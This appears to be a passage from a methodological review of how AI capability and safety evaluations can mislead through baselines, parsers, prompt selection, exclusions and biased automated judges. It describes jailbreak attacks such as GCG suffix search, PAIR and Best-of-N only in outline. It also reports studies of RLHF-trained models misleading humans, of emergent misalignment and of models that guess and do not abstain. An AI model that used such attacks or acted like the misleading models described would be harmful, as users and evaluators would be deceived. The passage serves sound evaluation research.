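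The choice of baseline can change the sign of an effect. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured the effect of including five example questions with bare answers in a prompt. The examples lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.7 points on average compared with a baseline that asked models to answer without reasoning first, but raised it by 2.9 points compared with one that forced them to answer without reasoning.

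Even a careful re-evaluation may understate a baseline. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3 per cent on MATH-500 for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B and 57.5 per cent for its instruction-tuned version. Some of that gap probably reflects a difference in skill, but a score so close to zero is a reason to read the outputs. In another study, described next, nearly all of the base model's outputs ran until they hit the length limit.

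### Parsers that fit the trained model

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, separated better answers from better formatting without training anything. Many mathematics tests ask for the final answer in a marked box, and many parsers look there first. Lyu generated outputs from released pairs of models, before and after reinforcement learning, and scored the same outputs with several parsers. For one pair, on 500 multiple-choice science questions, the gain from training depended heavily on the parser:

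| Where the parser looked for the answer | Measured gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | 30.6 |
| In the box or in a sentence stating the answer | 9.8 |
| In the box, then for letters anywhere in the text | 1.0 |
| On a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The starting model usually wrote something like "The correct answer is B", and training taught it to put the B in a box. The second row uses Lyu's own parser, and even the 9.8-point gain it shows is too large, because the parser missed answers that the starting model had written out in full.

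Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters and three multiple-choice tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with parsers taken from public code but 4.0 points with Lyu's parser. By that measure, 82 per cent of the gain came from formatting, or 77 per cent when other language models read the answers instead. On mathematics problems like those in the training, both models already boxed their answers, and formatting accounted for almost none of the gain measured with parsers that read only the box. This agrees with Hochlehnert and colleagues, who found that the gains on such problems were real.

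For a 32-billion-parameter pair, formatting explained only about 2 per cent of the gain, though the interval ran from −19 to 20 per cent. Lyu also wrote the prompts and chose which parsers to use on which tests, so the 82 per cent figure does not apply directly to any published result.

Each row of the table uses one parser for both models, so every row would pass the same-model test. The parser still favors the trained model in the first row, because only that model had learned where to put its answers.

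A strict parser can also make a capable starting model score almost zero. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers* (2026), the same outputs scored 3.5 per cent when the parser required a particular answer line and 43.4 per cent when they were scored by meaning. *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026) describes a starting model that scored 0 out of 200, although spot checks showed it reasoning to correct answers. Any training that taught this model to add the missing answer line would have appeared to produce a large improvement. To correct for this, the study used a language model to extract the starting model's answers.

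### The same design in safety research

The results so far in this section are mathematics and science scores, which measure capability and do not show that any particular safety finding is wrong. But many safety studies have the same design. Some test a model, apply safety training or a defence, test it again and report the difference. Others compare a new attack with an old one that somebody else wrote and tuned.

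Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measured how much routine choices can change a safety score. They ran one attack, GCG, on one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The researchers varied the chat template, the rule for which characters the attack may use, and the model's numerical precision. The score is an any-of-K rate.

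| Chat template | Characters allowed | Precision | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's | Strict rule | 16-bit | 0.85 |
| Meta's | Rule from a popular implementation | 16-bit | 0.78 |
| Meta's | Strict rule | 16-bit | 0.77 |
| Meta's | Strict rule, but with non-English characters and symbols | 16-bit | 0.73 |
| Meta's | Strict rule | 8-bit | 0.71 |
| No system message | Strict rule | 16-bit | 0.47 |

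A *system message* is a standing instruction that comes before the user's request. The attack success rate ranges from 0.71 to 0.85 across reasonable set-ups that include one, and drops to 0.47 without one. If a study tested an undefended model with the set-up that gives 0.85 and a defended model with no system message, a defence that did nothing would appear to stop 38 attacks in every 100.

These rates have no margins of error, and the smaller gaps could be noise. With 100 independent prompts per row, for example, chance could easily produce a gap of 8 points but not one of 30. The drop without a system message is therefore much better evidence than the order of the other five rows.

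Old attacks are especially likely to underperform when used as baselines. Beyer and colleagues found that one mistake in handling an invisible space character cut GCG's success rate on another model by 28 per cent. Such a mistake produces no error message, and a team testing its own new attack has little reason to look for it. GCG also has a reputation for being slow, partly because researchers usually run it with default settings that use many steps. It uses computing time more efficiently with far fewer. Running it properly still takes a lot of computation, since the defaults require 256,000 passes through the model for every prompt.

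A before-and-after study can have faults that are unrelated to how well the baseline was run. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training on human feedback made models more convincing but not more accurate. In one task, models answered questions about long stories. A published critique found that the training code had cut the stories to about 480 tokens, so the model usually could not have known the answer. This fault affected only one arm, because the starting model had not gone through this stage of training. The fault had changed the trained model itself, so improving the baseline's test could not correct it, and the critics had to train a model again. If the test had also cut the stories, both models would have been guessing, and the fault would have affected both arms.

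### Identical settings or each model at its best

Researchers who want more careful baselines disagree about how to run them. Tu and colleagues want the starting and trained models to use the same decoding setup and get the same number of attempts. They argue that if the settings change between arms and the study doesn't report it, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best sampling settings for each model separately and then keeping them fixed across tests.

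Identical settings are easy to check, but they can still favor one model over another. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do worse without their chat templates, while some base models may do better without one. A study that applies the same template choice to both may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

Running each model at its best settings avoids this problem but creates another, because the best settings found depend on how hard the researchers searched. Suppose two attacks both succeed half the time, and each test uses 100 prompts, so a score has a standard error of 5 points. The researchers test their own attack under ten equally good settings, with fresh prompts each time, and keep the highest score, but they run the rival attack only once. On average, their attack will score nearly 8 points higher. Using the same prompts in all ten runs would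 shrink this advantage but not eliminate it.

*Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes between generating outputs and scoring them. It covers capability tests and leaves out attacks on safeguards, but the distinction is useful for safety studies too. Under its guidance, scoring should always use the same criteria and graders for every model, while how far to standardise prompts and sampling depends on the study's goal. A study of whether a particular prompt suits one model better than another should hold the prompt constant, whereas a study of what a model can do should give it conditions in which it performs well.

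Using the same scoring program for every model is not enough if the program misses more of one model's answers, as the parser that read only the box did. Researchers can check for this by counting how often the program finds no answer in each arm.

To deal with searching, the Network advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions, report results on another, and record every setting they tried. In the example of the two attacks, testing the chosen setting on fresh prompts would remove the 8-point advantage. The Network suggests starting with 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and using the rest for the final score. On a safety set of 200 prompts, that leaves only 40 to 60 for the result, which is too few to separate most defences. It allows a smaller share for tuning when the set is large.

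Testing on data that wasn't used for tuning does not correct for unequal tuning. If the new method gets 50 rounds of tuning and the baseline gets none, their scores on fresh prompts can both be accurate and still compare a well-tuned method with an untuned one. Both methods need similar tuning, with the same number of trials or the same computing budget.

For safety claims, the choice between the two approaches depends on who controls the settings. If the developer fixes the system message, template or temperature, that setting is part of the product. If attackers can download the model and change every setting, the relevant figure is the failure rate under the settings that suit them best, and researchers should search for those settings as thoroughly for the old model as for the new one.

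When a study has used different settings for the old and new models, the easiest fix is to rerun the old model under the new model's settings. If its score barely changes, the settings explain little of the reported gain. If its score rises most of the way to the new model's, the settings explain most of the gain, and that improvement requires no training.

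## Different prompts, splits and exclusions

A comparison with identical settings can still be unfair if the conditions get different prompts, or if the researchers exclude more of one condition's outputs when they calculate the score.

### Mild and severe prompts

Suppose a model fails on 5 per cent of mild prompts and 40 per cent of severe ones. A team whose test set is 80 per cent mild will report a failure rate of 12 per cent (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40), while a team with equal numbers of each will report 22.5 per cent for the same model.

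Changing the mix can also hide a real improvement. Suppose training lowers the two rates to 4 and 35 per cent, so the trained model is safer on both kinds of prompt. If the researchers test the old model on the 80/20 mix and the trained one on the even mix, the reported rate still rises from 12 to 19.5 per cent.

*Reweighting* solves this problem. Researchers calculate each arm's failure rate within each category, then average the categories with the same weights for both arms:

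*reweighted rate = w(mild) × rate(mild) + w(severe) × rate(severe)*

Identical models both score 12 per cent when mild prompts have a weight of 0.8 and severe prompts 0.2, and both score 22.5 per cent when the weights are equal. Reweighting needs no new outputs, but it loses precision when an arm has few prompts in a heavily weighted category. For example, after reweighting to an even mix, an arm with 160 mild and 40 severe prompts has a standard error of 4.0 points, compared with 2.7 for an arm with 100 of each.

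Reweighting works only if both arms have prompts in every category and the prompts within each category are about equally hard in both arms. Researchers must also categorize each prompt by the request it contains. If they label a prompt severe because a model failed on it, the categories depend on the results.

The choice of weights can decide which model looks safer. Suppose a second model fails on 10 per cent of mild prompts and 30 per cent of severe ones. Its average failure rate is 14 per cent with the 80/20 mix, worse than the first model's 12, but 20 per cent with the even mix, better than the first model's 22.5. The second model looks safer whenever more than a third of the prompts are severe, so a paper should report the failure rate for each category as well as the average.

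Composite rankings also depend on their mix of tests. In October 2026, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index and reported that the top model's lead over the best open-weight model had widened from 3 points to 12. Harder tasks, new weights and a larger share of private questions could each have contributed.

Some prompts in safety sets are not harmful. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks using 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that complying with only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Of the other nine, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. In some categories, models answered 80 to 94 per cent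 of the requests without any attack.

A condition with more harmless prompts will look less safe if the study counts answers to them as failures. For example, if a fifth of the prompts are harmless and a model answers all of them and fails on 10 per cent of the rest, its reported failure rate will be 28 per cent.

Even testing every model on the same prompts can put some developers at a disadvantage. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some jurisdictions. A model whose developer permits answers to these questions would lose points for behaving as intended.

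### Testing on part of a dataset

Researchers often use only part of a published prompt set, to save computing time, to concentrate on harder prompts or to drop badly written ones. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and say that many papers document their selection poorly or not at all. A later team can't compare its score with the scores in these papers unless it reruns the older methods on its own prompts. Beyer and colleagues argue that the practice therefore uses more of the field's computing time than it saves.

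Choosing hard prompts biases a comparison if the choice depends on one arm's results. Suppose a test uses 100 severe prompts, each with a 40 per cent chance of producing a failure, and 100 mild prompts, each with a 5 per cent chance. The old model will fail on about 45 prompts. If the researchers keep those 45 as a hard subset, its recorded failure rate on them is 100 per cent. If they ran the old model on the subset again, it would fail on only about 36 per cent, because many of the original failures happened by chance. A new model that is no safer would therefore seem to have eliminated almost two thirds of the failures. Running both models afresh on the subset removes this gap.

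Beyer and colleagues set out the case for using small subsets of prompts. Fifty prompts can be enough to show that a strong attack works. In capability testing, 100 carefully selected questions can approximate a model's score on a general knowledge test of more than 15,000. Beyer and colleagues propose that each new dataset include a small fixed subset for quick experiments, while headline claims still require the full set. They also recognize the risk that reviewers will start to accept results from the subset.

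Their own experiments on GCG used the first 100 prompts in HarmBench. Anyone can repeat that selection, but the first 100 prompts may not be typical of the rest.

A complete public dataset can also be too small for the claim it has to support. Guan and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced *deliberative alignment*, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They reported that models such as o1 both refused more harmful requests and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones than the best existing models. Beyer and colleagues estimated the underlying counts from a published chart and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

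| Public test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (313 harmful requests) | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| XSTest (250 requests that look harmful but aren't) | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. The claim requires an improvement on both tests, but the XSTest result does not reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's findings sound, because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets. Outside researchers with only the public sets could not have confirmed the result.

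A study would need about 800 harmless prompts per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points at these rates. It would need fewer if it could pair the results. Beyer and colleagues point to 1,306 similar prompts in a newer dataset called CoCoNot.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

*Leakage* occurs when a model has trained on the test prompts or on material close to them. If only one arm has done so, it gets an advantage on the test that users won't see. Suppose an undefended model fails on 30 per cent of requests, and a defence lowers this to 20 per cent for unfamiliar requests and 2 per cent for requests like those in its training data. If 60 per cent of the test set resembles the training data, the defended model fails on 9.2 per cent of the test set. The measured improvement is about 21 points, about twice the 10-point improvement on unfamiliar requests.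 The same-model test cannot reveal leakage, because it holds the model fixed.

Beyer and colleagues ran a small experiment on a related kind of leakage. Many attacks search for text that makes the model begin its reply with a set phrase, and nearly all the phrases supplied with HarmBench begin "Sure, here". The researchers gave several models a harmless request for a blog post about a software library and measured the *loss* on a reply with this opening. The less likely a model is to write those words, the higher the loss. The phrase did not suit all models equally. Many of the safety-trained versions had extremely high losses, probably because their training data had used the same kind of opening as an example of what to avoid.

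This is indirect evidence, since the experiment used one prompt and did not measure how often any attack succeeded. But a model that avoids "Sure, here" even when the request is harmless may well resist attacks that aim for those words and remain vulnerable to others. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, fits this description. According to Beyer and colleagues, it resists other attacks that aim for the dataset's phrases relatively well but is still vulnerable to PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request.

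The standard precaution is to publish a single split of a dataset into training and test prompts. Beyer and colleagues would also like to see new test prompts released regularly, perhaps every quarter.

Comparing scores on public and private questions can show whether leakage has happened. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, makes this comparison for 86 models. On average, they scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. If the models had learned the public questions, they should have scored higher on them. The average could still hide one or two exceptions, but the high correlation makes large ones unlikely.

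### Excluding outputs after the test

Dropping outputs also changes which prompts count, and the change depends on how each model behaved. This problem affects studies of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues (2025), who named the effect, used a language model to grade the answers and left out incoherent ones when calculating the misaligned share.

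Suppose two models each give 100 answers, 10 of which are misaligned and coherent, and the misalignment rate excludes incoherent answers. If 95 of the first model's answers are coherent, its rate is 10/95, or 10.5 per cent. If 50 of the second model's answers are coherent, its rate is 10/50, or 20 per cent, which is nearly twice as high for the same number of misaligned answers.

The filter is reasonable because a model that writes nonsense half the time has not become safer by doing so. If the nonsense replaced good and bad answers at the same rate, a coherent version of the same model would give about 20 misaligned answers in 100, so 20 per cent would better describe its tendencies. The better figure would be 10 per cent if the nonsense replaced only good answers. The coherent answers alone don't show which of these happened, so a paper should report all three counts: 10 misaligned, 40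 acceptable and 50 incoherent.

Excluding refusals has a more drastic effect. A model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and complies with the other 10 has a failure rate of 10 per cent. Excluding the refusals raises that rate to 100 per cent. Refusals belong in the denominator because the test is meant to measure whether the model refuses.

Excluding runs that hit a time limit can lower the reported rate of harm. Suppose an AI agent would complete a harmful task in 20 of 100 runs if given enough time, but a time limit stops 15 of those 20. If the researchers exclude the stopped runs, they will report 5 harmful runs in 85, or 5.9 per cent. In a condition with a limit long enough for every run to finish, they would report 20 per cent. Excluding answers that a scoring program can't read amounts to assuming that they are harmful as often as the readable ones.

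Retrying can have the same effect as excluding answers. If a script asks the model again whenever an answer is incoherent or unreadable, and saves only the final answer, the published data will show no exclusions, but the score will still be the rate among acceptable answers, 20 per cent in the example rather than 10.

The effect of an exclusion also depends on the score. In the study by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues that compared 392 outputs with one, the judge wrongly marked as harmful some responses that contained only markers for an unknown word or the end of the text. Chouldechova and colleagues report that the researchers filtered these out. For an any-of-K rate, removing such a response has the same effect as marking it harmless, provided that other responses to the request remain. For an average, removing it also shrinks the denominator, so the rate is higher than if the response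 were marked harmless.

### Rates that count only some requests

Some measures leave out many requests by definition. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help. The paper's harm rate leaves out requests for which the model declined to fetch the page, as well as those for which its answer did not receive a usable label.

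The language of the request changed how often the models fetched the page, and therefore which requests counted. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and Lao:

| | English | Lao |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for which the model fetched the page | 39.5% | 100% |
| Harmful answers among those requests | 73.5% | 48.5% |
| Harmful answers among all requests (the product of the two) | about 29% | about 49% |

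The model had a lower harm rate in Lao than in English by the paper's measure, but it would have given far more harmful answers in Lao to someone who sent it all the harmful requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same reversal between English and Haitian Creole. Its harm rate fell from 44.4 per cent in English to 36.9 per cent in Haitian Creole, while harmful answers as a share of all requests rose from about 9 to 27 per cent.

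Nawal and colleagues recognised that the harm rates for different languages could cover different requests, so they made two further calculations. The first was the share of all scorable requests that led to both a fetched page and a harmful answer. The second compared languages only on requests for which the model had fetched the page in both. For the four closed models, harm on these matched requests was 19.4 to 39.1 points higher in all six other languages than in English. The ordinary harm rates were on average only 14.2 points higher than in English for the four languages with the least text on the web. In those languages, the models probably fetched pages for many extra requests that they then handled more safely, which lowered the ordinary rate.

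Counting all requests also has a weakness, because it treats a failure to understand as a safe result. Llama 3.2 3B fetched the page for 98 per cent of requests in Swahili, but only 10.8 per cent of the answers it then gave were harmful, compared with 40 per cent in English. Nawal and colleagues found that harm from the smallest models decreased mainly on requests they did not understand. An automated audit of the harmless answers these models gave when required to use Chinese or Hindi classed 40 per cent as real refusals. It classed 51.5 per cent as complaints about the language or failures to produce a usable answer. A more capable model might have done harm in those cases.

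### Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate

AA-Omniscience also produces a widely quoted score with a restricted denominator. Its *hallucination rate* takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share of these on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

*hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)*

Each model is therefore scored on a different set of questions. The rate for a model that answers 79 per cent correctly is based on the remaining 21 per cent, while the rate for one that answers 48 per cent correctly is based on the remaining 52 per cent.

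Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates for several leading models, and the company's results page gives the accuracy and net score of Claude Fable 5.2. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the missing numbers, marked "about" in the table, can be calculated.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions |
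|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. It can answer more questions correctly, which leaves fewer on which it could guess wrongly, though it guesses slightly more often on those. A reader who took the rate to mean "the share of answers that are made up" would rank the two models in the wrong order.

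The effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers, also differ. Changing this setting alone moves Carbon's rate by 7 points, from 4 per cent at medium effort to 11 per cent at high effort. Developers define their own settings, so "high" for one model may not match "high" or "max" for another. The 39-point gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5 is much larger than the change within Carbon, but Carbon's change does not show how much Opus 5.5's rate would change at a lower setting.

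The measure is still useful for checking whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the test that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. Accuracy alone would not reveal the resulting guesses. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 59 per cent, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it abstained.

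In this case, Astra also guesses wrongly far more often than Argon when wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions. Its accuracy was no higher than Fable's 79 per cent, so it must have answered at least 12 per cent of questions wrongly, against 2 per cent for Argon.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate does not show that the model is knowledgeable. In September 2026, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1 per cent. The company's Intelligence Index gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding hallucination.

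### Keeping every prompt in the count

The simplest solution is for researchers to decide on the list of prompts and the rules for refusals, empty answers and retries before they run either arm. Nawal and colleagues, for example, scored valid empty responses as harmless. Other researchers might score them differently, but the rule should be the same for both arms. If a prompt turns out to be defective, the researchers should remove it from both.

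When a study has already given its arms different prompt lists, the fairest comparison usually uses only the prompts that both arms received. Restricting it further to prompts on which both arms produced a usable output is riskier, because those prompts may be unusually easy or may be the ones on which both models are least cautious. This smaller set also shrinks with each added model. Its results should appear beside a rate calculated over all outputs.

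When outputs are missing or unusable, researchers can calculate the lowest and highest failure rates that the data allow. The lowest counts every missing output as safe, and the highest counts every one as a failure. For the two models with 10 misaligned answers each, this gives:

| | 5 answers excluded | 50 answers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Rate among the remaining answers | 10.5% | 20% |
| Misaligned answers among all 100 | 10% | 10% |
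| Lowest and highest possible rate | 10% to 15% | 10% to 60% |

The model with 50 exclusions could be from 5 points better to 50 points worse than the other model, so the data do not show which is more misaligned. These bounds rest on no assumptions about the missing answers, so they are often too wide to be useful.

Reading some of the excluded answers quickly narrows the bounds on the misalignment rate. If someone checked a random 20 of the 50 and found none misaligned, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than five of the 50 were. The highest plausible rate would fall from 60 to 15 per cent, the same as for the model with five exclusions.

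## Graders that err more on one arm than the other

A judge may make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on the other's, so two arms can be measured unequally even when they have the same prompts, settings and exclusion rules.

### How a judge's errors change the score

The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If a model's true failure rate is r, the judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of the remaining 1 − r, so

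*expected score = TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)*

A model that never fails will therefore score FPR, not zero.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time. The judge is right about 80 per cent of each system's outputs, yet the expected scores are 46 and 60 per cent. Only one pair of error rates per system fits those numbers:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
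| True failure rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score | 46% | 60% |

The judge misses more of A's failures than B's and wrongly flags more of B's harmless outputs than A's, so B looks 14 points less safe even though the systems are equally safe. Using the same judge on both arms does not guarantee a fair comparison, even if its accuracy is the same on both.

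If error rates were equal on both arms, they would only shrink the measured gap, as with the grader that missed half of all failures in both arms. The expected measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate).

### Style, length and format

Chouldechova and colleagues cite the case of Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive way of responding safely. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often marked these responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made on other models. Attacks can also mislead judges. An attack that adds a string of nonsense characters may make the model ramble, which some common judges mistake for compliance.

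Output length is another likely cause of unequal grader error. HarmBench found that measured attack success rates fell as models wrote more tokens, and Chouldechova and colleagues think it plausible that judges make different errors on longer text. The trend alone doesn't establish this, because the models' behavior could also have changed with length. To see how such errors would bias a comparison, suppose two models each fail 20 per cent of the time, and a judge with no false positives catches 90 per cent of failures in short answers and 70 per cent in long ones. The measured failure rate will be 18 per cent for a model that writes only short answers and 14 per cent for one that writes only long answers.

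Sometimes a grader's error rates are similar across arms. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The judge missed 24.7 per cent of harmful responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0 per cent of those from Grok 4.3, and they concluded that judge error did not affect their comparisons between models. However, the sample contained only 85 harmful responses from Gemini and 161 from Grok, so the true miss rates could still differ by more than 10 percentage points. The reviewers' final labels identified no harmful responses among 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how many of those models' harmful responses the judge would miss.

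### False positives over many attempts

A small false-positive rate can dominate an any-of-K rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless outputs, independently each time. A model that never does anything harmful would then have a measured one-shot rate of 1 per cent and an any-of-100 rate (the chance that the judge flags at least one of 100 outputs) of 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent.

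A judge's missed failures matter less as the number of attempts per prompt increases. If a judge has a 30 per cent chance of missing each harmful output, independently of the others, it has about a 3 per cent chance of missing all three harmful outputs for a prompt.

A grader's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a grader that misgrades one answer to a prompt will often misgrade similar answers. False positives, like real failures, add less to an any-of-K rate when they are concentrated on a few prompts. If they all came from 5 per cent of prompts, a model that never fails would have an any-of-K rate of at most 5 per cent, however many attempts it got.

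Evidence is mixed on how much this matters in practice. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many samples a model needed before an automatic checker accepted some answers and rejected others. Human experts found that 28 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong in the group needing the fewest samples, 35 per cent in the middle group and 49 per cent in the group needing the most. When correct answers are rare, wrong answers make up a larger share of those the checker accepts.

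Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found a smaller effect on harmful requests. Two people labelled 400 outputs that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. They confirmed 59 per cent of the flagged outputs from single greedy generations, and 54 per cent of those from repeated sampling where the judge had flagged only one output. After correction, the success rate of the GCG attack on Gemma 3 1B fell from 0.25 to 0.20 with one output and from 0.73 to 0.70 with 50 outputs. The 50-output rate changed little because most successful runs contained several flagged outputs, at least one of which was probably harmful. This correction would be too small if the judge tended to make the same mistake on every output for a prompt.

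*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that repeated sampling finds real failures. In its test of 50 harmful goals, with 100 attempts each and no special attack, different evaluation procedures gave sharply different success rates. An informal manual check put the rate at about 42 per cent.

### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is a much larger check of judges on attacked models. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models using five methods, including plain requests. StrongREJECT screened the outputs, and people then rated 6,642 of the flagged ones from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

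Four other judges then graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pair of model and attack. On average they did only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on which model's outputs they were grading. For plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45 per cent of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Adding judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

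The researchers also corrected the attack rankings by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request, went from the highest success rate to the lowest.

That reversal is a strong reason to distrust raw scores, but the corrected ranking is uncertain too. Multiplying by precision is right if each success rests on one flagged output. If a request has three flagged outputs and each has an independent 54 per cent chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 90 per cent, so multiplying by 0.54 would lower the score far too much. The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

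Labelling only flagged outputs saved a lot of work, since most attempts fail and people would have spent their time reading refusals. But as a result, the audit can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, or whether it missed more for some models than for others. It also can't show how accurate the other four judges would be on an ordinary run, where many outputs are plain refusals that are easy to grade.

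The audit also can't establish that StrongREJECT errs more often on Best-of-N outputs, because precision depends on how often an attack works as well as on the judge. A judge with a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent has a precision of 95 per cent for an attack that succeeds on half its outputs and 49 per cent for one that succeeds on a twentieth. To tell whether a difference in precision comes from the judge or from the attack's success rate, we need the false-positive rate, which can't be calculated without labels on unflagged outputs.

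The paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless outputs but gives their shares as 78 and 22 per cent, the reverse of what those counts imply. If the counts are right, people confirmed only 22 per cent of the flagged outputs as harmful, a much smaller share than in the study by Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, which used the same judge.

### Changing the judge or its instructions

A judge's error rates can change without any change in the underlying model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge the same stored responses from six models to 400 HarmBench requests.

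DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. Up to 20 points of that spread appeared between versions that differed only in surface wording. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The wording also changed some rankings. GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9 against 5.8 per cent) and safer under another (15.0 against 16.8). DeepSeek almost always ranked as the least safe model.

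Zhang had no human labels, so the study does not show which wording is most accurate. But it does show that editing the judge's prompt between an old result and a new one can distort the comparison. Switching from the wording that gives DeepSeek its highest rate to the one that gives its lowest would look like a safety improvement that removed almost two thirds of the harm. The team could not correct for this by applying the same adjustment to every model, because the same change of wording lowers GPT-4.1's rate by 2 points and leaves MiniMax M2's at 0.5 per cent.

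Replacing the judge model causes the same problem. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 19.8 points in an earlier release. They warn against reading the smaller increase as progress, because the judge, models, prompts and attacks had all changed.

### Grading again and correcting the rates

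The first repair is to regrade all the stored outputs from both arms with one frozen judge, keeping its model version, instructions, temperature and threshold fixed. This removes any difference caused by changing the judge, but the frozen judge may still grade one arm more accurately than the other.

To measure those, people need to label a random sample of flagged outputs and a random sample of unflagged outputs from each arm. They should not know which arm an output came from or what the judge decided. The corrected rate for each arm is then

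*corrected rate = score × (harmful share of flagged outputs) + (1 − score) × (harmful share of unflagged outputs)*

For the two systems in the opening example, typical results from 200 labels of each kind would be:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 46% | 60% |
| Harmful outputs among 200 flagged | 165 | 150 |
| Harmful outputs among 200 unflagged | 44 | 25 |
| Corrected rate | 49.8% | 50.0% |

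For B, the calculation is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125 = 0.50, so the false gap of 14 points disappears. If people had labelled only the flagged outputs, the corrected scores would have been 38 and 45 per cent, and half of the false gap would have remained.

The correction adds uncertainty. If each score came from 1,000 independent outputs, the 95 per cent interval for the corrected difference would extend about 6 points either way, even with 800 labels in total. For an any-of-K rate, the unit to label is the prompt. Reviewers can read a prompt's flagged outputs until they confirm one as harmful. They also need to check the unflagged outputs for a sample of the prompts without a confirmed failure.

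Human labels also contain errors. Timm and colleagues had reviewers recheck the 84 responses where the judge disagreed with the first human label, and the reviewers changed 18 of the labels. Rechecking disagreements alone can only make the judge look better, because it misses cases where the judge and the first reviewer made the same mistake. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of agreements.

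### When the correction becomes unstable

If a study already has estimates of the judge's error rates, it can rearrange the formula for the expected score:

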